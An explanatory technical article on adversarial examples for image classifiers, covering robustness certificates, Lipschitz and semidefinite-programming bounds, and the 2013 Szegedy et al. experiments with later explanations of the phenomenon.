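# Adversarial Examples and the Use of Semidefinite Programming to Analyse and Design Neural Networks

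## What a robustness certificate is and what semidefinite programming does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Typically, the input is an image that a neural network labels correctly, and the altered version looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Since researchers found such inputs for deep image classifiers in 2013, others have proposed many defences, usually tested by running known attacks. A defence that passes these tests may still fail against a better attack. A robustness certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, alters the classifier's answer. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation also used in control theory and combinatorics, is one way to compute such proofs.

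### Scores, margins and perturbation limits

The simplest neural network classifier is a stack of layers. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, write it as follows. The input is a list of numbers $x^0$, which for an image are the brightnesses of the pixels. Each layer multiplies the list before it by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function to every entry of the result:

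$$x^{i} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{i-1}x^{i-1}), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(t,0).$$

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of $x^i$ is the output of one neuron. (Real networks also add a constant to each entry before the ReLU, which doesn't affect anything below.) From the last layer, the network computes a score $f_j(x)$ for each class $j$ as a weighted sum, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The ReLU's kink at zero makes it hard to compute the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified input. Without the ReLUs, the layers would reduce to a single matrix and this distance would have a closed formula.

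The margin is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

A positive margin means the network classified the picture correctly. If the scores for cat, dog and horse are 7, 4 and 1, the margin is 3 when the picture shows a cat and −3 when it shows a dog.

The size of a perturbation $\delta$ is commonly measured in one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. In a 28-by-28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has $\ell_\infty$ size 0.1 and $\ell_2$ size $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 in both norms, so it is the larger change in $\ell_\infty$ but the smaller in $\ell_2$. Any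 statement about robustness must therefore include both the norm and the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make.

### Why an attack gives a lower bound and a certificate an upper bound

For a given norm and limit on perturbation size, the worst-case margin is the smallest margin that any permitted perturbation can produce. If it is positive, the classifier is right on every permitted version of the input. The worst-case error is the share of test inputs for which it is not positive. Deciding whether a permitted perturbation can make the margin zero or negative is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known method that always finds the answer can take time exponential in the size of the network.

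An attacker can use any permitted perturbation that makes the margin negative, even if another would reduce it further. The PGD attack (projected gradient descent) searches for one by repeatedly moving the image a short way in the direction that most reduces the margin, and returning it to the permitted region whenever it leaves. If the margin turns negative, the perturbed image is an adversarial example, and the original input counts towards the worst-case error. If the margin stays positive, an adversarial example may still exist. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas explain in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming* that the function being searched is not convex, so a gradient method can be expected to find only a local optimum and may miss a more damaging perturbation. The attack's success rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error.

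To certify an input, one computes a provable lower bound on its worst-case margin, rather than exhibiting one bad perturbation as an attack does. If the bound is positive, the input is safe within the perturbation limit. If it is negative, either the input is vulnerable or the bound is too loose to tell. The certified error is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong or that lack a certificate, and it is an upper bound on the worst-case error. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attack and verification as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides.

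Suppose that on 1,000 test images PGD succeeds on 120, including those the classifier gets wrong without any change, and that 700 correctly classified images have certificates. The worst-case error then lies between 12% and 30%. A stronger attack could raise the lower bound, but no attack within the same limit can push the error above 30%, because the certificates cover every permitted perturbation, however an attacker finds it.

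The guarantee also holds for only one network, one input, one norm and one limit, so a certificate against small pixel changes does not cover a rotated image. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) add that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong at an input can have a certificate that it stays wrong at every input within the limit. Certified error therefore gives credit for a certified input only if the classifier also gets it right. They also distinguish robustness from the ability to prove it. A network may resist every small perturbation even though no available method can show this, while a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have margins so small that its certificates are of little use.

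### From a margin to a certified radius

The cheapest certificate uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. In the $\ell_2$ norm, $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for all $x$ and $\delta$, where $f(x)$ is the whole vector of scores. Write $\Delta = f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ for the change in the scores. The lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $j$ changes by $\Delta_y - \Delta_j$. That is the dot product of $\Delta$ with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and such a vector has length $\sqrt 2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

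$$|\Delta_y-\Delta_j| \le \sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The lead over every rival is at least $m(x)$ to begin with. It cannot vanish while $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$ is below $m(x)$, so the answer is safe for every perturbation shorter than

$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a margin of 3 and $L=2$, the radius is about 1.06. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove the formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and build a training method on it. The $\sqrt 2$ appears because the shortest way to close a gap of $m$ between two scores is to lower one by $m/2$ and raise the other by $m/2$, a movement of length $m/\sqrt2$. If the Lipschitz constant is all we know about the network, we can't prove a larger radius. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows this with a function that attains the bound.

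In practice nobody knows $L$ exactly for a large network. An upper bound on $L$ still gives a valid certificate, but the radius shrinks in proportion to the overestimate, which can be very large. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this on a small convolutional network, using a close variant of the formula. After ordinary training the median certified radius was 0.012, while DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest damaging perturbation, found perturbations with a median length of 0.97, about 80 times larger. They attribute a factor of about 40 to their bound being larger than the network's real Lipschitz constant, which they could only estimate from the steepest gradients they found. When they trained a network to have a large margin relative to the bound, the median certified radius rose to 1.02. This is still modest in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.02 on 784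 pixels guarantees safety only against changes of up to $1.02/28 \approx 0.036$ per pixel. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that a method aimed directly at the $\ell_\infty$ norm had certified 0.1 for more than 94% of examples with the same architecture.

### Relaxation, on a problem with three variables

One can also drop the Lipschitz constant and bound the worst-case margin directly for the input at hand. Raghunathan and colleagues take each wrong class $j$ in turn and maximise $f_j - f_y$ over the permitted perturbations. If the maximum is below zero for every wrong class, the input has a certificate. The maximum itself is out of reach, but any upper bound on it that lies below zero does the same job. So the task is to find good upper bounds on maxima that nobody can compute, and a problem small enough to solve by hand shows how semidefinite programming does it:

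$$\text{maximise } -(xy+yz+zx) \quad\text{with } x, y, z \text{ each between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

The expression is linear in each variable when the other two are fixed, so its maximum occurs at a corner of the cube, where every variable is 1 or −1. At least two of the variables are therefore equal. If all three are equal, the value is −3, and if exactly two are equal, it is 1, so the true maximum is 1.

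With a hundred variables there would be $2^{100}$ corners, and listing them would be hopeless. A quick way round is to treat $xy$, $yz$ and $zx$ as three unrelated numbers, each between −1 and 1. Setting all of them to −1 gives 3. This is a relaxation, an easier problem that admits every solution of the hard one and possibly more, so its maximum can only be equal or higher. The bound of 3 is true and also poor. If $xy=-1$ and $yz=-1$, then $x$ and $z$ are equal and $zx$ has to be $+1$; the relaxation has thrown that connection away. (The LP relaxation of a neural network, which treats each neuron separately, loses information in much the same way.)

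### Positive semidefinite matrices and lifting

A symmetric matrix $P$ is positive semidefinite, written $P \succeq 0$, if $u^\top P u \ge 0$ for every vector $u$. Equivalently, the entries of $P$ are the dot products of some list of vectors, $P_{ij}=v_i\cdot v_j$. A semidefinite program (SDP) is the problem of optimising a linear function of such a matrix under linear constraints on its entries. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Semidefinite Programming Relaxations of Non-Convex Problems in Control and Combinatorial Optimization*, write it using a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive semidefinite. An ordinary linear program is the special case in which the matrix is diagonal.

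The condition $P\succeq0$ is nonlinear but convex (Vandenberghe and Boyd, 1996, *Semidefinite Programming*). If $u^\top Pu$ and $u^\top Qu$ are non-negative for every vector $u$, so is their average, which means that the average of two permitted matrices is also permitted. Because the problem is convex, every local optimum is global, so a solver cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum as PGD can. Standard solvers find the optimum to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

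Lifting is the step that turns a problem full of products into an SDP. Put the variables into a vector $v=(x,y,z)$ and form the matrix of all their products:

$$P = vv^\top=\begin{pmatrix}x^2&xy&xz\\ xy&y^2&yz\\ xz&yz&z^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The objective is now $-(P_{12}+P_{23}+P_{13})$, which is linear in the entries of $P$, and the limits on the variables become $P_{11},P_{22},P_{33}\le1$, which are linear as well. All the difficulty has moved into the requirement that $P$ really have the form $vv^\top$. That requirement amounts to two conditions: $P\succeq0$, and $P$ has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The rank condition is the one that is not convex. The relaxation drops it and keeps the other:

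$$\text{maximise } -(P_{12}+P_{23}+P_{13}) \quad\text{with } P_{ii}\le 1,\; P\succeq0 .$$

Semidefiniteness by itself already rules out the bad solution from before. A matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else gives $u^\top Pu = 3-6=-3$ for $u=(1,1,1)$, so it is not permitted. The best permitted matrix is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},$$

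with value 1.5. Its entries are the dot products of three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, since the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2. This is a good picture of what the relaxation does. In the original problem each variable is confined to a line, where three points at distance 1 from the origin cannot all be opposite one another. The relaxation replaces the numbers with vectors and lets them spread out, and 120 degrees is as far apart as three of them can get. The bound falls from 3 to 1.5, against a truth of 1.

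This construction is modelled on an earlier one for MAXCUT, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. In *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995), Goemans and Williamson replaced each node's label of 1 or −1 with a unit vector and proved that the solution yields a split with expected weight at least 0.87856 times the optimum. For neural networks, by contrast, Li and colleagues report that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a radius within a constant factor of the true one unless P = NP.

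A ReLU can also be written with products of variables, so the same lifting applies to a network. The vector $v$ then contains the number 1, every input and every neuron. With 784 inputs and 500 neurons, $P$ has 1,285 rows and about 826,000 distinct entries. A semidefinite program of that size is hard to solve in practice, even though it can be solved in polynomial time.

### Duality, or a proof that anyone can check

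The value 1.5 came from a particular matrix, and a sceptic could ask how anyone knows that no other matrix does better. Expanding $(x+y+z)^2$ and rearranging gives an identity that answers the question:

$$-(xy+yz+zx)=\tfrac12\,(x^2+y^2+z^2)-\tfrac12\,(x+y+z)^2 .$$

Each square in the first bracket is at most 1, so the first term is at most 1.5. The second term subtracts a square, which is never negative, so the whole expression never exceeds 1.5. A reader can check this with one line of school algebra, without a solver. The same argument works for the relaxed problem, with $P_{11}$ in place of $x^2$ and so on, because $P\succeq0$ ensures that the quantity replacing $(x+y+z)^2$ is non-negative.

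The coefficients of one half were a choice. Put non-negative weights $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3$ on the three squares instead:

$$-(xy+yz+zx)=\lambda_1x^2+\lambda_2y^2+\lambda_3z^2-\big[\lambda_1x^2+\lambda_2y^2+\lambda_3z^2+xy+yz+zx\big].$$

If the bracket is never negative, the expression is at most $\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3$. The bracket equals $v^\top M v$ for the matrix $M$ with the weights on its diagonal and ½ everywhere else, so the condition is $M\succeq0$, a linear matrix inequality in the weights. Looking for the smallest bound of this kind is another semidefinite program, the dual of the first:

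$$\text{minimise } \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3 \quad\text{with } M\succeq0,\;\lambda_i\ge0 .$$

Weights of 1 satisfy the condition and give a valid bound of 3. The bracket is then half of $(x+y)^2+(y+z)^2+(z+x)^2$, so this is the same as bounding each product separately. Weights of ½ also satisfy the condition and give a valid bound of 1.5. Weights of 0.4 would give 1.2, but they fail the condition because the bracket is −0.2 at $x=1$, $y=-1$, $z=0$, so they don't prove that bound.

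Any weights that satisfy the matrix inequality give a valid upper bound, even if other weights would give a tighter one. Boyd and Vandenberghe show this for problems with quadratic objectives and constraints by multiplying each constraint by its weight, adding everything up, and using the semidefinite condition to discard a term of known sign. In this example, both programs have an optimal value of 1.5, because the matrix with the 120-degree vectors reaches 1.5 and the weights of ½ prove that no permitted matrix can exceed it. *Relaxations and Randomized Methods for Nonconvex QCQPs* (d'Aspremont and Boyd, 2003) notes that the two optimal values are always equal under a mild technical condition. The gap between 1.5 and the true maximum of 1 comes from dropping the rank condition, so further computation on this relaxation cannot remove it.

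A solver can stop early, or a heuristic can guess the weights, and the certificate is still sound as long as the final matrix passes the test. Rounding errors can make the matrix fail. If a solver returns 0.4999 for each weight, $M$ has an eigenvalue of −0.0001 and the proof fails. Adding 0.0001 to each weight repairs the proof and raises the bound from 1.4997 to 1.5.

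## The 2013 experiments that found adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, submitted on 21 December 2013. They were studying what the units inside an image classifier respond to, not security, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, that Szegedy's team expected changes to the background or the object's shape but found changes that were almost invisible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* became one of the starting points for research on attacks and defences, and was runner-up for the first Test of Time award from ICLR, the conference that published it (ICLR, 2024).

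### Earlier attacks on other classifiers

Attacks on classifiers began about ten years before these experiments. A linear spam filter gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. In 2004 and 2005, Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could get past such a filter with a few changes that left the email readable, such as misspelling the words that counted most against it or adding words typical of legitimate mail. By 2013 some researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli recall that when Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, their strongest attack worked on only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov credited the nonlinearity, but their attack was of a kind that suits linear classifiers.

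In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used gradient descent to get malicious files past a classifier. The classifier computes a number $g(x)$, positive for a malicious file and negative for a legitimate one, and the attacker lowers $g$ while keeping the modified file within a maximum distance of the original. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF was almost always enough to get it past a linear support vector machine. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking the substitute. Biggio and colleagues also altered an image of a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier took it for a 7, though it only weakly resembled a 7.

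Small neural networks at first looked much more resistant to the attack than support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions where the gradient of $g$ is close to zero and the descent stopped after a few steps or never started. When they added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files, the attack worked on the networks too.

This work came out a few months before the December paper, but the two groups worked independently. Goodfellow (2018) recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the December paper, and that his first written record of Szegedy's finding is an email from 2012.

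### The search for the smallest perturbation

Take an image $x$ with $n$ pixels, each between 0 and 1, and choose a wrong label $l$. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{with } \mathrm{label}(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^n .$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced it with the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which is small when the network gives the label $l$ a high probability:

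$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l) \quad\text{with } x+r\in[0,1]^n .$$

The penalty constant $c$ sets the price of a large perturbation. If $c$ is tiny, the optimiser makes whatever change it takes to reach label $l$. If $c$ is large, $r$ stays close to zero and the label doesn't change. The best value lies at the crossover, which they located with a line search, solving the problem again for each new $c$. (The paper asks for the smallest $c$ at which the label changes. With $c$ multiplying the size of the perturbation, as in the printed formula, it has to be the largest.)

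A linear classifier with two classes shows why this works. Suppose the score for label $l$ is 3 below the other label's, and each unit moved in the best direction narrows the gap by 2, so the boundary is 1.5 away. With the usual logistic loss and no pixel limits, $c=0.2$ gives a perturbation of length 2.6, which ends 1.1 past the boundary. At $c=1.5$ the length is 0.95 and the label doesn't change. At $c=1$ the perturbation is exactly 1.5 long, so it ends on the boundary.

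"Intriguing properties of neural networks" uses box-constrained L-BFGS to solve each problem. This standard optimiser estimates the curvature of the objective from its most recent gradients and keeps every variable within its range. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, gives the gradients with respect to the pixels, so the attacker needs to know the network's weights. The procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex. A deep network's loss is not convex in the pixels, so the length of $r$ is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest image with label $l$. The PGD attack instead limits the size of the perturbation and searches within that limit for the one that most increases the loss.

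### What the search found

Most of the measurements come from six small classifiers for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. Three were linear, with different amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Two were networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, which map their input smoothly into the range from 0 to 1. The last was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input. For each classifier, the table gives the average distortion at which accuracy on the training images fell to 0%. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{784}=28$ gives the $\ell_2$ distance.

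| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion per pixel | $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid network, 100-100-10 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid network, 200-200-10 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

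The 100-100-10 network made far fewer mistakes on ordinary digits than the linear classifiers did, but the perturbations needed to make it misclassify a digit were no larger. Heavy weight decay more than doubled the perturbation needed for a linear classifier, but that classifier got one in five ordinary test digits wrong.

Random noise did much less harm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, about 16 times the adversarial distortion, left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images for either sigmoid network.

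The group also attacked two much larger networks. AlexNet was a leading classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The group displayed a randomly chosen set of altered pictures, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". QuocNet had about a billion parameters and had learned its features without labels from some 10 million YouTube images. The group made a car detector built on those features miss cars in the same way.

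The MNIST perturbations are not so tiny by comparison. Goodfellow later measured the distances between MNIST digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s, and found that the closest pair, a 4 and a 9, was 2.83 apart. A classifier that gets both right must change its answer somewhere on the line between them, so at least one of them is within 1.42 of a decision boundary. An average perturbation of 1.6 over all images is still striking, since 2.83 is the minimum distance over the whole collection, but the evidence that the changes are invisible comes mostly from the photographs.

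### Transfer to other networks

To test whether each network has its own accidental weak spots, Szegedy and colleagues gave the images perturbed for one classifier to the others. The 100-100-10 network misclassified 20.3% of the images made for the 200-200-10 network, which misclassified 6.6% of those made for the 100-100-10 network. Larger noise caused no errors in either case.

The group had trained all of those networks on the same images, so it then split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. It trained networks A (100-100-10) and B (123-456-10) on one half, and network C, with the same layout as A, on the other. This time the group perturbed images from the test set, where each network had an error rate of about 2% before perturbation.

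| Change to the test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A, distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

They concluded that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal". At the original size the evidence for this is weak, because C still classified 94% of the images correctly and the perturbations raised its error rate only 3.5 percentage points more than noise did. This may be due more to the search than to the networks. A minimal perturbation moves the image only just across A's boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary will often still classify it correctly. Enlarging the perturbation tests whether its direction also harms C, and C's error rate of 43%, against 2.7% for noise, is strong evidence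 that it often does. The other pairings across the two halves gave error rates between 22% and 50%. However, an enlarged perturbation has length 2.8, about the distance between Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9, and all three networks were small, fully connected and built for the same ten digits. The experiment also did not use one perturbation for many images, which is what "universal perturbation" later came to mean.

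Better evidence came in 2016, when Liu and colleagues built perturbations against four ImageNet networks at once and tried them on a fifth, an experiment Goodfellow shows in his lecture. The fifth network's accuracy fell to between 0% and 6%, depending on which network they had held out. The perturbations averaged about 17 brightness steps per pixel, ten times the AlexNet figure from 2013. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker has no reason to prefer a minimal perturbation. Minimal perturbations measure how sensitive a classifier is, but a security test should let the attacker do as much damage as possible within a limit.

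The 2013 paper also reports a small trial of training on adversarial examples. While a 100-100-10 network was learning MNIST, the group kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some with new ones and mixed the pool into the training data. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the pixels. These error rates are for ordinary digits, and the group did not report whether the new network was harder to attack. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* (2014), written for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, raises the possibility that such training merely moves the adversarial examples elsewhere.

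### Dense like the rational numbers

For every network and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a nearby image that the network got wrong and that neither a test set nor random noise would have revealed. They acknowledged that they didn't know how much of the space around an image consists of such errors. They guessed that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, and so almost never turn up in a test set, but are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that there is one near virtually every test image.

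*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the idea with a classifier that decides whether a number is positive or negative and gets it wrong exactly when the number is rational. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test. Yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number it gets right. The paper then raises the question of why a deep network would learn such a strange function.

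The set of errors cannot literally be dense, because a dense set would come arbitrarily close to every image, while the Lipschitz certificate guarantees a safe neighbourhood around any image with a positive margin. The size of that neighbourhood was still unknown. L-BFGS could only bound it from above, by finding errors at a distance of about 1.6. Bounding it from below requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the same paper contains a first attempt at one, computed layer by layer.

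Small random noise can miss the errors even if they are not rare. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel moves an image along any one fixed direction by a random amount whose standard deviation is also $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. Suppose the boundary is a flat surface 1.6 away from the image and everything beyond it is an error, so that half of the space is wrong. At $\sigma=0.1$, the noise would have to move the image 16 standard deviations to cross the boundary, which never happens in practice. At $\sigma=1$, it would cross about 5% of the time. The networks did much worse than that at $\sigma=1$, but they have nine wrong classes and curved boundaries.

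### The linear explanation

This flat picture is close to the explanation that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a year later. Take a single linear unit with weights $w$, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by

$$w^\top(x+\eta)-w^\top x = w^\top\eta ,$$

which is largest when every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. The change is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight is $\bar w$, that comes to $\varepsilon\bar w n$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\bar w=0.05$ and 784 pixels, the output moves by 3.9. If the signs were random and the weights equal in size, the typical change would be $\varepsilon\bar w\sqrt n$, or 0.14. Many changes that are individually negligible add up, provided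 they all push the same way.

On this account, adversarial examples require neither depth nor strong nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, whose error rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel moved by 0.25 in the worst direction. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable in the same way because their designers keep them nearly linear to make them easy to train. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and sigmoid networks operate mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve. When they moved an image steadily along the sign of the gradient, a deep network's scores changed almost linearly and its wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches, which contradicts the view that errors lie in fine, isolated pockets.

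Linearity would also account for transfer. Two classifiers that learn the same task from different samples should end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the other. To test this, they attacked a deep network and looked at the images that both it and a simpler classifier got wrong. A linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and an RBF network, whose units respond only close to particular points, did so 54.3% of the time. They don't claim that linearity explains every mistake, or every mistake that transfers.

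They also tested rival explanations. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should cancel the quirks out, but an ensemble of twelve still had an error of 91.1% under attack. A model that learned the distribution of the images, and so might have recognised unnatural ones, had an error of 97.5%. A shallow RBF network got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. All these figures are for $\varepsilon=0.25$, which allows perturbations of up to 7 in $\ell_2$ distance, much larger than those of 2013.

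The number of pixels cannot be the whole explanation. If we replace every pixel with four identical copies, each with the original pixel's weight, the attacker's effect $\varepsilon\bar w n$ becomes four times as large. But so does the output $w^\top x$ that the attacker must overcome, so the attack needs the same $\varepsilon$. High dimension makes a linear classifier fragile only if the output grows more slowly than the sum of the absolute weights, which depends on how well the weights match the images.

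### What theorems on random networks add

For random weights, which match no image in particular, we can estimate the distance from an input to the boundary. Suppose the input $x$ has $d$ entries and each entry of a linear unit's weight vector $w$ is drawn from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$. The output $w^\top x$ is then typically about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ in size, and $w$ has length about 1, so the input lies about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ from the boundary. This distance is the root-mean-square size of the input's entries, so the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation needed to reach the boundary is about the size of one typical pixel value.

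Several theorems extend this to networks with many layers. Daniely and Schacham proved it in 2020 for random fully connected ReLU networks whose layers get narrower. Others relaxed the condition on the widths. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that a single gradient step is enough for networks with two layers. In the other direction, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, any perturbation that changes the answer must be at least of order $1/\sqrt n$ times the size of the input. The safe neighbourhood therefore exists for random networks, but it shrinks relative to the image as the number of pixels grows.

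Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove the corresponding result for them. Their network answers yes or no according to the sign of an output $H(x)$. Three facts hold with high probability over the random weights:

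- the output is at most some constant $a$ in size;
- its gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$;
- within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

Throughout that ball the gradient therefore has length at least $2C/3$. If the output is positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ lowers it by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3},$$

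which is more than $a$, so the sign changes. (If the output is negative, the same argument works uphill.) The distance $2a/C$ doesn't grow with the size of the image, and it is of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ when most entries of the input are not close to zero. The full theorem replaces the continuous path with one gradient step and holds with probability at least 0.95.

The word "most" in the title refers to networks with random weights. The proof also needs a fixed number of layers, widths that don't increase too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would cover the ReLU. Because the networks are untrained, the theorem doesn't establish how far training moves the boundary from real images. It shows that a convolutional network can be fragile before it is trained on any data, so fragility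 doesn't require bad training data or overfitting.

### Explanations that start from the data or the features

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several other explanations, which look for the cause in what networks learn. According to one, ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. According to others, natural images occupy a thin region of the input space, and adversarial examples lie outside it, where training does little to constrain the network's answer. Another possible cause is large singular values in the weight matrices, which permit large Lipschitz constants.

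Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, object that explanations based on geometry or data don't identify a mechanism inside the network that makes one perturbation succeed and another fail. They propose superposition as the mechanism. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles, so changing its representation of one concept also changes others. In artificial settings where they controlled the amount of superposition, it was enough to create adversarial examples. Superposition is therefore a possible cause of the vulnerability of real image classifiers, but these results don't show how much it contributes.

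The dependence on image size also appears in trained networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares the same kinds of image at different resolutions. On one dataset, the mean squared change per pixel in an untargeted attack fell about fifteenfold, from 0.00067 at resolution 64 to 0.000043 at resolution 400. The study also finds that real images violate the assumptions of the theorems that derive adversarial examples from high-dimensional geometry alone, because each class occupies a small, concentrated region. It leaves open whether the effect comes from the geometry, the structure of image data or something specific to deep networks.

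## The layer-by-layer bound in the 2013 paper

In the 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues also computed an upper bound on AlexNet's Lipschitz constant, one layer at a time. Scaman and Virmaux wrote in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that, to their knowledge, this was the first such bound for a neural network. The bound takes a few lines to derive and gives a valid certificate, but for AlexNet the certified radius is far too small to be useful.

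### Deriving the product of norms

Take a single layer, $\phi(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. If both are positive their distance stays the same, if both are negative it becomes zero, and if their signs differ, replacing the negative one with zero brings them closer. The same then holds for the $\ell_2$ distance between two lists of numbers, so

$$\|\phi(x+r)-\phi(x)\|_2 \le \|W(x+r)+b-Wx-b\|_2=\|Wr\|_2\le\|W\|\,\|r\|_2 .$$

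Here $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$, also called its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A change in the layer's output is a change in the next layer's input, so the factors multiply:

$$\|f(x+r)-f(x)\|_2\le \|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\,\|r\|_2 .$$

The product of the norms is therefore an upper bound on $L$, and putting it into $r=m(x)/(\sqrt2\,L)$ gives a certified radius.

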